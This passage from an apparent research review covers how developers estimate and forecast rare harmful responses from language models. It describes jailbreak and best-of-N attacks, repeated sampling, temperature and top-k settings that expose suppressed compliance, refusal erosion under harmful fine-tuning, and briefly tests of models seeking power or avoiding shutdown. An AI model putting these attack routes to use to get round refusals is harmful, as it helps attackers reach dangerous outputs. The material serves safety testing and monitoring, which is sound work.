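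Eight tokens are only about six words, so the judge scores only the start of an answer. Its score can't show whether useful instructions will follow, and it will miss a response that refuses first and complies later. Kapoor and colleagues checked the scores against full responses by sampling 100 responses for each of 540 combinations of request and jailbreak and scoring them with a different judge. The rank correlation between the tree score and the share of harmful responses was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. For each request, the jailbreak with the highest tree score worked 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as one chosen at random.

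These results support using the score to decide which prompts to examine first, but they cannot confirm that very small scores are accurate. If the true probability of a harmful response is 0.002, 100 samples will contain none 82% of the time.

The short horizon caused clearer problems when the researchers used the score to choose the best jailbreak. In one test, an automated attacker wrote a series of jailbreaks for a DeepSeek model and used the tree score to decide which ones to develop. At least one of the final jailbreaks worked in 73.3% of runs, but the one with the highest tree score worked in only 31.7%.

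### Extrapolating between two models

Logit path extrapolation also uses a copy of the model with its refusals removed, but it measures the steps between the two instead of weighting individual responses. The tester mixes the logits of the two models at every token:

mixed logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × refusal-removed logits

At α = 0 the mixture is the copy with refusal removed, and at α = 1 it is the original. The tester samples responses at values of α where compliance is common enough to measure and plots the logarithm of the compliance rate against α. The tester then fits a straight line to these points and extends it to α = 1.

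The two-opening model shows why a straight line is plausible. The mixture's refusal gap changes linearly from the copy's gap to the original's. When the gap is large, the probability of complying, 1/(1 + e^gap), is close to e^(−gap), so its logarithm is also nearly linear. The line bends as compliance becomes common, so the method ignores points where the model complies at least half the time.

Suppose the copy has a gap of −2 and the original a gap of 10. The mixture complies 26.9% of the time at α = 0.25 and 1.8% of the time at α = 0.5. A line through these two points predicts 0.008% for the original model, compared with a true rate of 0.0045%. This is a good estimate, and it needs only a few hundred samples to measure the two rates. But real responses involve many tokens and many ways to comply, so for them the straight line is only an empirical pattern. If the true curve becomes steeper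 beyond the measured points, the estimate could be too high by a large factor.

The method's developers tested it on Qwen3 4B. They took harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Logit path extrapolation separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. The method can therefore rank requests by risk using fewer responses, but its probability estimates could be less accurate than the ranking.

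It also did better than importance sampling in this test. However, the test used the refusal-removed model alone as the proposal, without the blending, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used, so the result does not show which method is better when each is at its best.

Like importance sampling, the extrapolation is unreliable when the original model complies in a way that the refusal-removed copy does not. The mixtures will mostly comply in the copy's way, so extrapolating from them will give the wrong probability. Unlike importance sampling's errors, these do not average out over repeated tests.

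### Amplifying what training changed

Instead of estimating a rare probability, a tester can try to make the rare output appear. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research update from an interpretability company, does this by exaggerating the difference between two checkpoints:

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

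Here α is positive and can be much larger than 1. The software samples each token from the amplified logits, so the responses come from a hypothetical model that has moved further in the same direction.

One of its experiments is close to the early-warning problem. The researchers followed a small model, OLMo 2 1B, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and repeatedly asked it to say something hurtful about a birthday party, a mildly harmful request.

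| Stage of training | Compliance, ordinary sampling | Compliance, amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 in 50,000 | – |
| 5% complete | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| 30% complete | 1 in 300 | – |
| Finished | 1 in 100 | – |

After 5% of the run, ordinary sampling showed only that the compliance rate was below about 0.006%. The amplified model already complied 4% of the time, an early sign of a change that ordinary sampling would not show clearly until much later.

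A small shift in the refusal gap would be enough to produce this pattern. If the gap falls from 10 to 9.6, the probability of complying rises only from 0.0045% to 0.0068%. With α = 20, the value used in this experiment, the amplified gap is 9.6 − 20 × 0.4 = 1.6, which corresponds to a 17% probability of complying. A temporary drop of 0.4 would look identical, so the method could raise a false alarm. The experiment followed only one request, in one run where compliance increased. To learn how often false alarms occur, a developer would also have to apply the method to runs where the model still refuses at the end.

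In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When they asked it an unrelated question about a marriage, about 1 in 10,000 responses was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 after amplification. Across different mixtures of good and bad advice, amplification made harmful responses 10 to 300 times as common.

This factor varies, so a tester cannot divide by it to recover the original rate. Goodfire says the method finds undesired behaviours and does not measure how common they are. An amplified model might still help with measurement if it were used as the proposal distribution for importance sampling. Samples from it would tend to reflect whatever the latest training had changed, which could include ways of producing harmful output that removing the refusal direction would miss.

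### Comparing the estimators

Research on estimating such small probabilities in language models began with a simpler problem, which Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, credit Wu and Hilton with formalising. The problem is to estimate how often a model will produce one particular token when its inputs come from a known distribution, such as random strings of English words. The model uses greedy decoding, so the input is the only source of randomness.

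The Alignment Research Center is a nonprofit whose paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports experiments on models with one, two or four layers and tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to the compute of about 65,000 forward passes, far too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens. Importance sampling over the inputs gave the best estimates. The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or logits and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token.

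ARC is nonetheless more interested in activation extrapolation, because it does not depend on finding an example. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to reverse, no search will find an input that produces a given code. But treating the codes as random still gives that code's probability. A harmful behaviour with a well-hidden trigger could be similar.

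The choice of scoring rule can decide which estimator looks best. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability q and an estimate p is:

loss = q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling over inputs often returns zero for the rarest tokens. The original experiments dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted formula. But fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which no developer would have.

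Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. They used it to compare the best activation-based method from the earlier work with their own new method, which moves the activations towards the rare output in stages. When both kinds of error counted about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate.

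A constant error matters less for an early warning than it does in these comparisons. If an estimator is always three times too high, its estimate still doubles when the true probability doubles. An error that changes during training is more serious, and could arise if the proposal gradually stops matching the ways the model complies. Neither study tested for this, and both used small models and single-token outputs, a setting very different from a chat model's refusals.

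### What can run at every checkpoint

A developer who saves many checkpoints has to consider how much compute each method takes. The figures below are rough estimates for one request at one checkpoint.

| Method | Work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal gap | 1 forward pass | A score for the first token |
| Bounded continuation analysis | Up to 255 short forward passes and 256 judge calls | A lower bound on harmful beginnings |
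| Model diff amplification | About 100 responses, running two checkpoints together | Examples, but no probability |
| Logit path extrapolation | About 200 to 900 responses, running two models together | A ranking and an approximate probability |
| Importance sampling | 500 to 1,000 responses, plus a forward pass of the original model for each | A probability |
| Plain sampling | 10,000 responses or more | A probability, if harm is not too rare |

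With 300 requests and responses of 300 tokens, 1,000 samples per request come to 90 million tokens. On hardware that generates 10,000 tokens a second, this takes two and a half hours, not counting the judge. Plain sampling with 10,000 responses per request takes about 25 hours, while computing the refusal gap takes seconds.

Only the refusal gap and similar scores clearly need little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. Bounded continuation analysis may also be practical on every checkpoint, since its passes are short and many can run together. Importance sampling and logit path extrapolation make more sense at a few planned checkpoints, or when a score that needs less compute has changed. Amplification is useful at the same points, because its examples can show a tester what kind of harm to look for and whether the importance sampling proposal covers it.

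Importance sampling could take less work if a tester reused old responses. The tester could sample responses from one fixed proposal distribution, label them once and save them, because the judge's labels don't depend on which checkpoint is being tested. For each new checkpoint, the tester would then only have to run a forward pass on each saved response to compute new weights. Using the same responses every time would also remove some of the random variation between checkpoints.

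But a saved set can represent only the kinds of harmful response it already contains. If the model learned to comply in a new style, the saved responses would become less probable, and the estimate could fall while the real danger grew. The proposal would also no longer switch to the exact model under test, so the weights would become more uneven as training went on.

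## What do sampling settings and repeated attempts do to a small probability?

The estimates in the last section depend on how the software turns logits into text. Angell and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, but a company might deploy the same model at 0.6 and discard unlikely tokens. Users can also send the same request as many times as they like. Changing the settings or repeating the request can turn a negligible probability of harm into a large one, and some settings reduce the probability to zero.

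### Temperature and cut-offs

Temperature divides every logit, so it also divides the refusal gap. In the model with two possible openings, the probability of complying at temperature T is:

P(comply) = 1/(1 + e^(gap/T))

With a gap of 6 and the same weights, the model complies 0.0006% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 0.25% at 1 and 4.7% at 2.

Most systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual methods. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

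With a gap of 6, the refusing token has a probability of 99.75%. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only that token, so the model can never comply. Top-k sampling with k of 2 or more keeps both tokens, so the probability of complying stays at 0.25%.

The table shows how often the two-opening model complies under five combinations of settings. The last column uses the default Llama 3.1 settings listed in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) and assumes that the software applies the temperature before the cut-off.

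| Refusal gap | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0006% | 0.25% | 4.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 11.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 11.9% | 0 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 37.8% | 26.9% | 15.9% |

A top-p cut-off brings back the sudden change that sampling was supposed to avoid. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, the probability of complying stays at zero until the gap falls to 2.2, then jumps to 10%. With the Llama settings, the cut-off excludes the complying token until the gap falls to 1.3, when plain sampling at a temperature of 1 would already produce compliance 21% of the time. A tester who samples with these settings could therefore miss most of the drift, while the raw refusal gap would show it from the start.

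The raw gap, by contrast, suggests some current risk even where the deployed system has none. The target-string log-probability can mislead in the same way. If even one token of the harmful text falls outside the cut-off, the system cannot produce that text, whatever its raw probability. A developer therefore needs raw probabilities to detect early changes and samples drawn under the deployed settings to measure current risk. Anyone who can change those settings, including every user of an open-weight model, can remove the protection the cut-off provides.

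Sampling settings must stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 has the same effect on this model as training that halves its refusal gap, so an unrecorded change would look like a safety failure. A monitor also needs distributional reproducibility, which means that repeated runs give the same outcomes at the same rates. Joshi and colleagues distinguish this from exact repetition of the text, which matters less here.

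### Tests of decoding settings

Lin and colleagues built a program that searches for harmful responses among all the texts a model could produce under given settings. It counts a response only if it is at least one ten-thousandth as likely as a typical response of the same length. They gave it 128 harmful requests and up to ten minutes for each.

On Llama 3.1 8B with default settings, the search found a harmful response to 24.2% of the requests. With top-k sampling, it found one for more than 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens even when nearly all the probability is on a refusal, so the search can usually still reach a compliant response.

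These percentages measure how many requests could get a harmful response, not how often a user would see one. With the same number of tokens, plain sampling under the default settings found harmful responses to only 11.7% of the requests. The 24.2% could be too low, since the search ran out of time on about 70% of the requests for this model.

For 30 of the 128 requests, Llama seemed safe under its default settings but not under others. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overfitted to the defaults. A simpler explanation for at least some of these cases, based on the two-opening model, is that the default cut-off hides compliance that was already there. Better training can still reduce what a looser setting exposes. Lin and colleagues also tested a model after latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations while teaching it to stay safe.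 The search found no harmful responses under that model's default settings, and with a k of 5 it found them for only 2.3% of requests.

High temperatures weaken refusals in ordinary sampling too. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took the prompts that each of seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each. For five of the models, the table shows the share of these prompts that received at least one coherent non-refusal.

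| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |

Some of the prompts were harmless ones that the models had refused unnecessarily, so these figures are not rates of harm. At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of single responses were still coherent refusals. The other 8.1% includes gibberish as well as compliance. With its usual top-p of 0.9, Llama produced incoherent text 70.5% of the time at a temperature of 1.5 and almost always at 2, so Howard and colleagues had to use a different cut-off method to test it. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would have counted nearly all of that text as compliance.

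The two-opening model roughly matches how fast Llama's refusals weakened as the temperature rose. On one of the three sets of prompts, 0.3% of responses were not coherent refusals at a temperature of 1, 1.4% at 1.5 and 8.0% at 2. If every prompt had a refusal gap of 5.8, the model would give 0.3%, 2.0% and 5.2%. Gibberish may account for some of the difference at 2.

Other evidence suggests that the two-opening model exaggerates the effect of temperature. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured how often models responded harmfully to randomly altered requests at a temperature of 1, and used the results to predict the rates at four other temperatures. His formula is:

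p(T) = e^(−α(1 − 1/T)) × p(1)^(1/T)

Here α is the part of the model's resistance that temperature does not affect. If α is zero, this is nearly the same as the two-opening model, and a probability of 0.25% at a temperature of 1 rises to 5% at a temperature of 2. If α is 2, close to the average Biroli fitted for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same probability rises to only 1.8%. Including α made the prediction errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller. A tester should therefore measure the effect of a new temperature instead of calculating it from the refusal gap.

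### A gate that hides the drift

Howard and colleagues' method, refusal-gated decoding, protects refusals at high temperatures. The software first generates the opening of the greedy response and compares it with a list of refusal phrases. If the opening matches, the software finishes and returns the greedy response. If not, it discards the opening and samples a new response at the high temperature. At a temperature of 2, this raised the share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%, and typically added only 2 to 4% to the response time for prompts the model does not refuse.

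This is a useful safeguard, but it makes sampled behaviour a worse warning sign. At a temperature of 2 and a refusal gap of 1, the two-opening model would comply 37.8% of the time, but the gate reduces this to zero because the greedy opening is still a refusal. When the gap falls to −1, the gate no longer blocks compliance, and the probability of complying jumps from zero to 62.2%. A developer who uses such a gate therefore has more reason to track the raw gap.

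The gate also depends on a list of phrases. It missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, and most of the refusals it missed across the seven models opened with wording not on the list. Further training that changed how a model words its refusals could therefore weaken the gate without making the model any less likely to refuse.

### Asking the same question again

If each attempt has an independent probability p of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one in n attempts is:

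P(success within n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An output with a probability of 0.001 per attempt has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. If p is the probability per attempt, an attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance. For the two-opening model with a gap of 6, that is 280 attempts at a temperature of 1, 15 at a temperature of 2 and about 113,000 at 0.5. A top-p of 0.9 excludes the less likely opening from sampling, so repeated attempts never produce it.

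By the same arithmetic, a clean test gives little assurance against repeated attempts. Under the 3/n rule from the last section, p could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 safe responses, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that 1,000 attempts have no more than a 10% chance of producing a success, the tester would need about 28,000 samples, all of them safe.

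Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much repetition can matter even without a jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, unchanged, at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9. With one response to each request, three different judges all reported an attack success rate of 0%. With 100 responses to each, and a request counted as broken if any response succeeded, the rate depended heavily on the judge:

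| Judge | Requests broken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal review by one of the researchers | about 42% |

The 100% figure means only that every request received at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of these responses were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. Repetition also magnifies the errors of better judges. With 100 attempts per request, a judge that mislabels 0.7% of safe responses as harmful would count about half of the requests as successes even if every response were safe. The informal review had no written criteria, but it largely agreed with the strictest automated judge about which successes were real, so most of the 50% figure probably does reflect compliance.

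These requests drew harmful responses despite the top-p cut-off. Real models have many possible openings, and a response can turn harmful after its first token, so a cut-off protects them less completely than it protects the two-opening model.

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, found instead that about three responses per request revealed most of the harmful behaviour they could observe, with diminishing returns after that, but they never sampled more than five. If a model responds harmfully 30% of the time, the chance of seeing a harmful response rises from 30% with one sample to 66% with three and 83% with five, so each extra sample adds less. If the probability is 0.1%, the chance with five samples is only 0.5%, and each further sample adds almost as much as the first. The study's returns diminished because the behaviour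 was either common enough to appear in the first few samples or too rare to show up in five.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

The formula for repeated attempts applies to a single request, where the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of that chance over a set of requests can shrink much more slowly, because attempts succeed on the easy requests first and the harder ones remain.

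Suppose half of a large set of requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on. The share of requests with no success is 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. This share halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, so it follows a power law, proportional to n^(−0.3) after n attempts, even though the probability that any single request has had no success falls exponentially.

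If a small number of attempts showed where such a curve was heading, a tester could predict the result of many more. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried this with an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of each request, with changes such as random capitalisation. They used 159 harmful requests and up to 10,000 attempts on each, and fitted this curve to the attack success rate (ASR):

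−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

With b = 0.3, multiplying the number of attempts by ten halves −log(ASR). A 50% success rate would rise to 71% after one tenfold increase and to 84% after a second. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the measured rate rose from 41% after 100 attempts to 78% after 10,000.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000. On text, the forecasts missed the final success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points, which is accurate enough to be useful. But they were consistently too low where the final success rate was high, and underestimating the rate is more dangerous for a developer than overestimating it.

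The random alterations mattered as well as the repetition. Repeating an unaltered request 500 times at a temperature of 0 gained very little, as expected from greedy decoding. When the researchers sent an altered request that had already worked once again, it succeeded only about 20% of the time. Success therefore depended partly on the wording and partly on chance in sampling.

### Does the curve really follow a power law?

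Biroli argues that the exponent does not stay constant. He tested five open-weight models, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of each request, and made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests. As the number of attempts grew, the exponent rose from about 0.1 to above 2. At an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of unbroken requests by only a fifth, while at 2 they reduce it a hundredfold. A forecast that holds the early exponent fixed therefore overstates safety, which is consistent with Hughes and colleagues' underestimates.

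The dispute is about how common very hard requests are. In the invented set above, each tenfold drop in probability halved the number of requests, and this constant ratio produced the power law. Biroli instead assumes that the logarithm of the success probability follows a roughly normal distribution across requests. Very hard requests are then rarer than a power law requires, and their number shrinks by a larger factor with each further tenfold drop in probability, so the exponent keeps rising.

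Biroli fitted his model to 100 altered versions of each request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after as many as 10,000 versions. His predictions for two Qwen models were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for an earlier method that assumes a true power law. This supports his account of the curve's shape, but his method doesn't reduce the sampling needed, since he sampled 300 responses to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 per request, to predict the result of 10,000 single responses.

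He also explains why some researchers have seen the curve turn exponential after many attempts. A test set is finite, so eventually only its hardest requests are left. Suppose that no request in the invented example has a probability below 0.01% per attempt. The unbroken share would fall from 11% after 1,000 attempts to 2.5% after 10,000 and 0.0003% after 100,000. The final drop occurs because the test set is finite, so a developer can't use it to judge the harder requests that users might send.

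Some requests might also never break. Under stricter judging, all 10,000 attempts failed on up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests. The chance of success per attempt on these requests could be zero or as high as 3 in 10,000, and the data are not enough to tell which. This matters for forecasting because Hughes and colleagues' formula always approaches 100% success, but if a tenth of the requests are unbreakable, the success rate would level off at 90%.

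The choice of judge can raise or lower these curves. On the same responses, one of Biroli's automated judges labelled 4.4% as harmful and another 0.3%. In a blind check, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's harmful labels and 79% of the second's. His main results use the more lenient judge, and he cautions that the fitted levels don't measure how often a person would judge a response harmful. The curve kept its shape under both judges.

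A false success can also make a model look safer. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request as soon as the judge reported a success. If a person later overturned that verdict, the request usually counted as unbroken even though it had not received all of its attempts. This made attack success rates for some models appear to level off.

### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Users send a deployed model far more requests than any tester can try. Jones and colleagues developed a way to use a much smaller test to forecast how dangerous the worst of these requests will be. They used three proxies for the probability of a useful harmful answer, all described earlier: the probability of one fixed harmful text, the keyword probability, and the share of sampled responses that contain the keyword.

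For each of the 19 dangerous topics, another model wrote 100,000 requests meant to draw out the information. The researchers removed any request that contained the keyword and split the rest into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They forecast the highest probability in each deployment and compared it with the measured value.

The forecast extends a line through the most dangerous requests in the test set. If a test set has 1,000 requests, the highest probability in it estimates the value that one request in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest estimates the value that one in 100 reaches. The researchers convert each probability p to a score:

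ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare each one is:

ψ(n) = c + d × ln n

Here ψ(n) is the score that one request in n reaches, and c and d are the fitted constants. To forecast a deployment of 100,000 requests, they set n to 100,000, find the score, and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose one request in 100 has a probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−4. The line here goes through only these two points to keep the arithmetic short.

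| Rarity of the request | Probability | −ln p | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.22% (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 |

The score rises by 0.41 for each tenfold increase in rarity, which is the same as dividing −ln p by 1.5. Going from the worst of 1,000 requests to the worst of 100,000 takes two tenfold steps, so −ln p falls from 9.2 to 4.1, and e^(−4.1) is about 1.7%. The worst of 100,000 requests is therefore forecast to work about once in 60 attempts, even though none of the 1,000 test requests had a probability above 1 in 10,000.

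The double logarithm keeps the forecast between 0 and 100%. A straight line through the ordinary logarithms would multiply the probability by 100 at each step, so the forecast would reach 100% at 1 in 100,000 and soon exceed it.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, provides the theoretical support. For many distributions, the largest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that becomes a straight line on this kind of plot, so the researchers call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. They give reasons to expect a Gumbel tail here, but the theory does not guarantee one or determine how many test requests are needed to reach the straight part of the curve.

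### How accurate were the forecasts?

Gumbel-tail forecasts of the worst request's probability of producing a fixed harmful text were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumes that the scores of all requests follow a normal distribution, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 requests to 90,000. Even if every forecast in that 72% was off by a full factor of ten, an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude means the other 28% were off by a typical factor of about 3,000. A developer who makes one forecast can't tell which group it is in.

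Larger test sets reduced the average error from about 2.0 orders of magnitude (a factor of roughly 100) with 100 requests to 1.3 (a factor of roughly 20) with 1,000. The line depends on only ten points, so small changes in them matter. In the worked example, halving the probability of the top 1-in-1,000 request would lower the forecast for 1 in 100,000 from 1.7% to 0.6%, and doubling it would raise the forecast to 3.9%.

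The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Overestimating is the safer error for this purpose, but the method is still biased. In a related experiment on choosing between two models to write test requests, Jones and colleagues found that the overestimate grew as the forecasts extended further.

They made two other kinds of forecast from the same line:

| Forecast | Score used | Average log error, Gumbel-tail | Average log error, simpler method |
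|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among n requests | Fixed harmful text | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | Keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, with one response per request | Fixed harmful text | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row extends the formula for repeated attempts to requests with different probabilities by replacing (1 − p)^n with the product of (1 − p) over all n requests. The chance of at least one harmful output can be large even when each request is unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 requests has a probability of 1 in 100,000, that chance is 63%.

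The most realistic test, run on Claude 3.5 Haiku, used the share of sampled responses that contained the keyword. It covered only topics where none of the first 100 requests worked more than half the time. The average log error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. When a deployment included a request that worked more than half the time, the forecast had predicted this in 75% of cases.

This result looks far better than the one for fixed texts, but the task was easier. The simulated deployments had at most 10,000 requests, and the probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred samples, which leaves much less room for error on a logarithmic scale. The average absolute error was still considerable, at 12 or 17 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). The keyword search could also count a refusal as a match if it mentioned the ingredient.

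The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. Here the requests were 100,000 sets of instructions from an imagined company deploying the model. For the worst of them, the method's average absolute error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

### More requests, not more training

The longest forecasts of the worst request extrapolated from 100 requests to 90,000. In a plain-language summary of the work, Jones and colleagues suggest testing a few thousand requests to forecast the risk from millions. The calculation is just as easy at that scale, but they have not checked its accuracy there because measuring the true answer would take too much compute.

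All of the forecasts depend on the deployed model receiving the same kinds of requests as the tester used. The experiments met this condition by design, because both sets of requests came from the same pool. Real attackers look at which requests come closest to working and adjust the next ones, so they can reach a dangerous request much sooner than random draws from the pool would. The researchers did not test the method against such attackers or with different kinds of requests after deployment.

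The forecasts rely on probabilities of fixed texts under the model's full distribution at a temperature of 1, so they do not carry over to a system that uses another temperature or a top-p cut-off.

Finally, the forecasts assume that the model stays the same. Jones and colleagues suggest using the method as a live monitor that estimates how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk, measured in further requests to one fixed model. The line is a function of the number of requests and does not describe how c and d would change with further training. A developer could refit the line at every checkpoint, using the same test requests each time so that chance differences between test sets are not mistaken for changes in the model. This would estimate the worst-case risk at each checkpoint but would not forecast the risk at the next one.

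## Do refusal probabilities fall before refusals do during fine-tuning?

To test the early-warning hypothesis directly, researchers can measure a probability score and actual refusals at the same series of checkpoints and see which changes first. Few have published this comparison, and those who have describe the two as falling together. None of the fine-tuning studies below reports measuring a change in the score before a change in refusals.

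### How to calculate lead time

Lead time is the number of training steps between a monitor's alarm and a change in behaviour:

lead time = step where behaviour crosses its threshold − step where the score crosses its threshold

A positive value means the score gave a warning, and a negative value means the alarm came too late. The alarm was false if the score crosses its threshold but behaviour never does, and the monitor missed the change if only behaviour crosses.

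The result depends heavily on choices unrelated to the model. Suppose a tester has 300 harmful requests in three groups of 100. The groups' refusal gaps start at 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5, and each gap shrinks by 1 every 100 training steps. The tester uses the model with two possible openings and measures compliance both by greedy decoding and by sampling one response per request at a temperature of 1.

| Training step | Mean refusal gap | Compliance, greedy decoding | Expected compliance, sampling |
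|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 4.5 | 0% | 2.9% |
| 300 | 3.5 | 0% | 7.2% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0% | 15.5% |
| 500 | 1.5 | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| 600 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 42.4% |
| 700 | −0.5 | 66.7% | 57.6% |

The next table gives the lead time for two alarm rules and three definitions of a change in behaviour.

| Alarm rule | Greedy compliance reaches 5% (step 500) | Sampled compliance reaches 5% (step 300) | Sampled compliance reaches 1% (step 100) |
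|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap has fallen by 1 (step 100) | 400 steps | 200 steps | 0 |
| Mean gap has fallen by 3 (step 300) | 200 steps | 0 | −200 steps |

All six values come from the same training run, so a researcher could show a long lead by choosing a sensitive alarm and greedy decoding, or no lead by choosing a sensitive test of behaviour.

If the developer saves a checkpoint only every 500 steps, all of these thresholds appear to be crossed at step 500, so all six measured lead times are zero. In general, the measured lead time can be wrong by almost one checkpoint interval in either direction.

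Low thresholds also raise false alarms. A compliance rate of 1% is three compliant responses out of 300, and the model at step 0 would produce three or more in about 14% of tests. A fair comparison requires both thresholds to raise false alarms equally often in training runs where refusals do not weaken.

A correlation between the score and behaviour cannot replace this calculation. In the example, the mean gap falls and sampled compliance rises at every checkpoint, so their rank correlation is exactly −1. It would be −1 whether the score leads behaviour by 400 steps or lags it by 200.

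### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

Three studies measured models' output probabilities during or after training on harmful data: *GradShield*, which tracks the refusal gap; *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026); and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that write code.

| Study | Models and training data | Checkpoints | Score | Behaviour | Which moved first |
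|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GradShield* | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B; 100 harmful examples | By training step | Logit of "I" minus logit of "Sure" | Share of harmful questions answered without a refusal phrase | Together |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B; mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples | By epoch (one pass through the data) | Average probability of 50 "safety tokens" | Share of harmful prompts answered safely | Together |
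| Tian and colleagues | Five models; 300 harmful examples | Before training and after 600 steps | Refusal-opening probability, 22 phrases | Attack success rate on three sets of harmful coding requests | Unknown |

*GradShield* reports that in all three models, the gap starts to drop at the same time as the attack success rate starts to rise. "Sure" replaced "I" as the most probable first word within 10 to 15 steps in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and within 20 to 25 in Llama-2. Even if the gap moved slightly earlier, the warning could hardly have lasted longer than this switch, and a developer would have had to check the gap at nearly every step to see it.

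For any one request, the gap must fall before the greedy response changes, but the average gap gives little warning if some requests start with a gap close to zero. This may have been true of Qwen2.5, since "I" was the most probable first word on only about 85% of harmful prompts before training.

Wang and colleagues chose their safety tokens by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model. They fed the instruct model's safe responses to both models and picked the 50 tokens whose average probability rose most from the base model to the instruct model. The top ten include "cannot" and "assistant", but also "I", "or", "can" and a comma. During fine-tuning, the average probability of the 50 tokens on harmful prompts fell along with the share of safe responses, a pattern they call "synchronized degradation".

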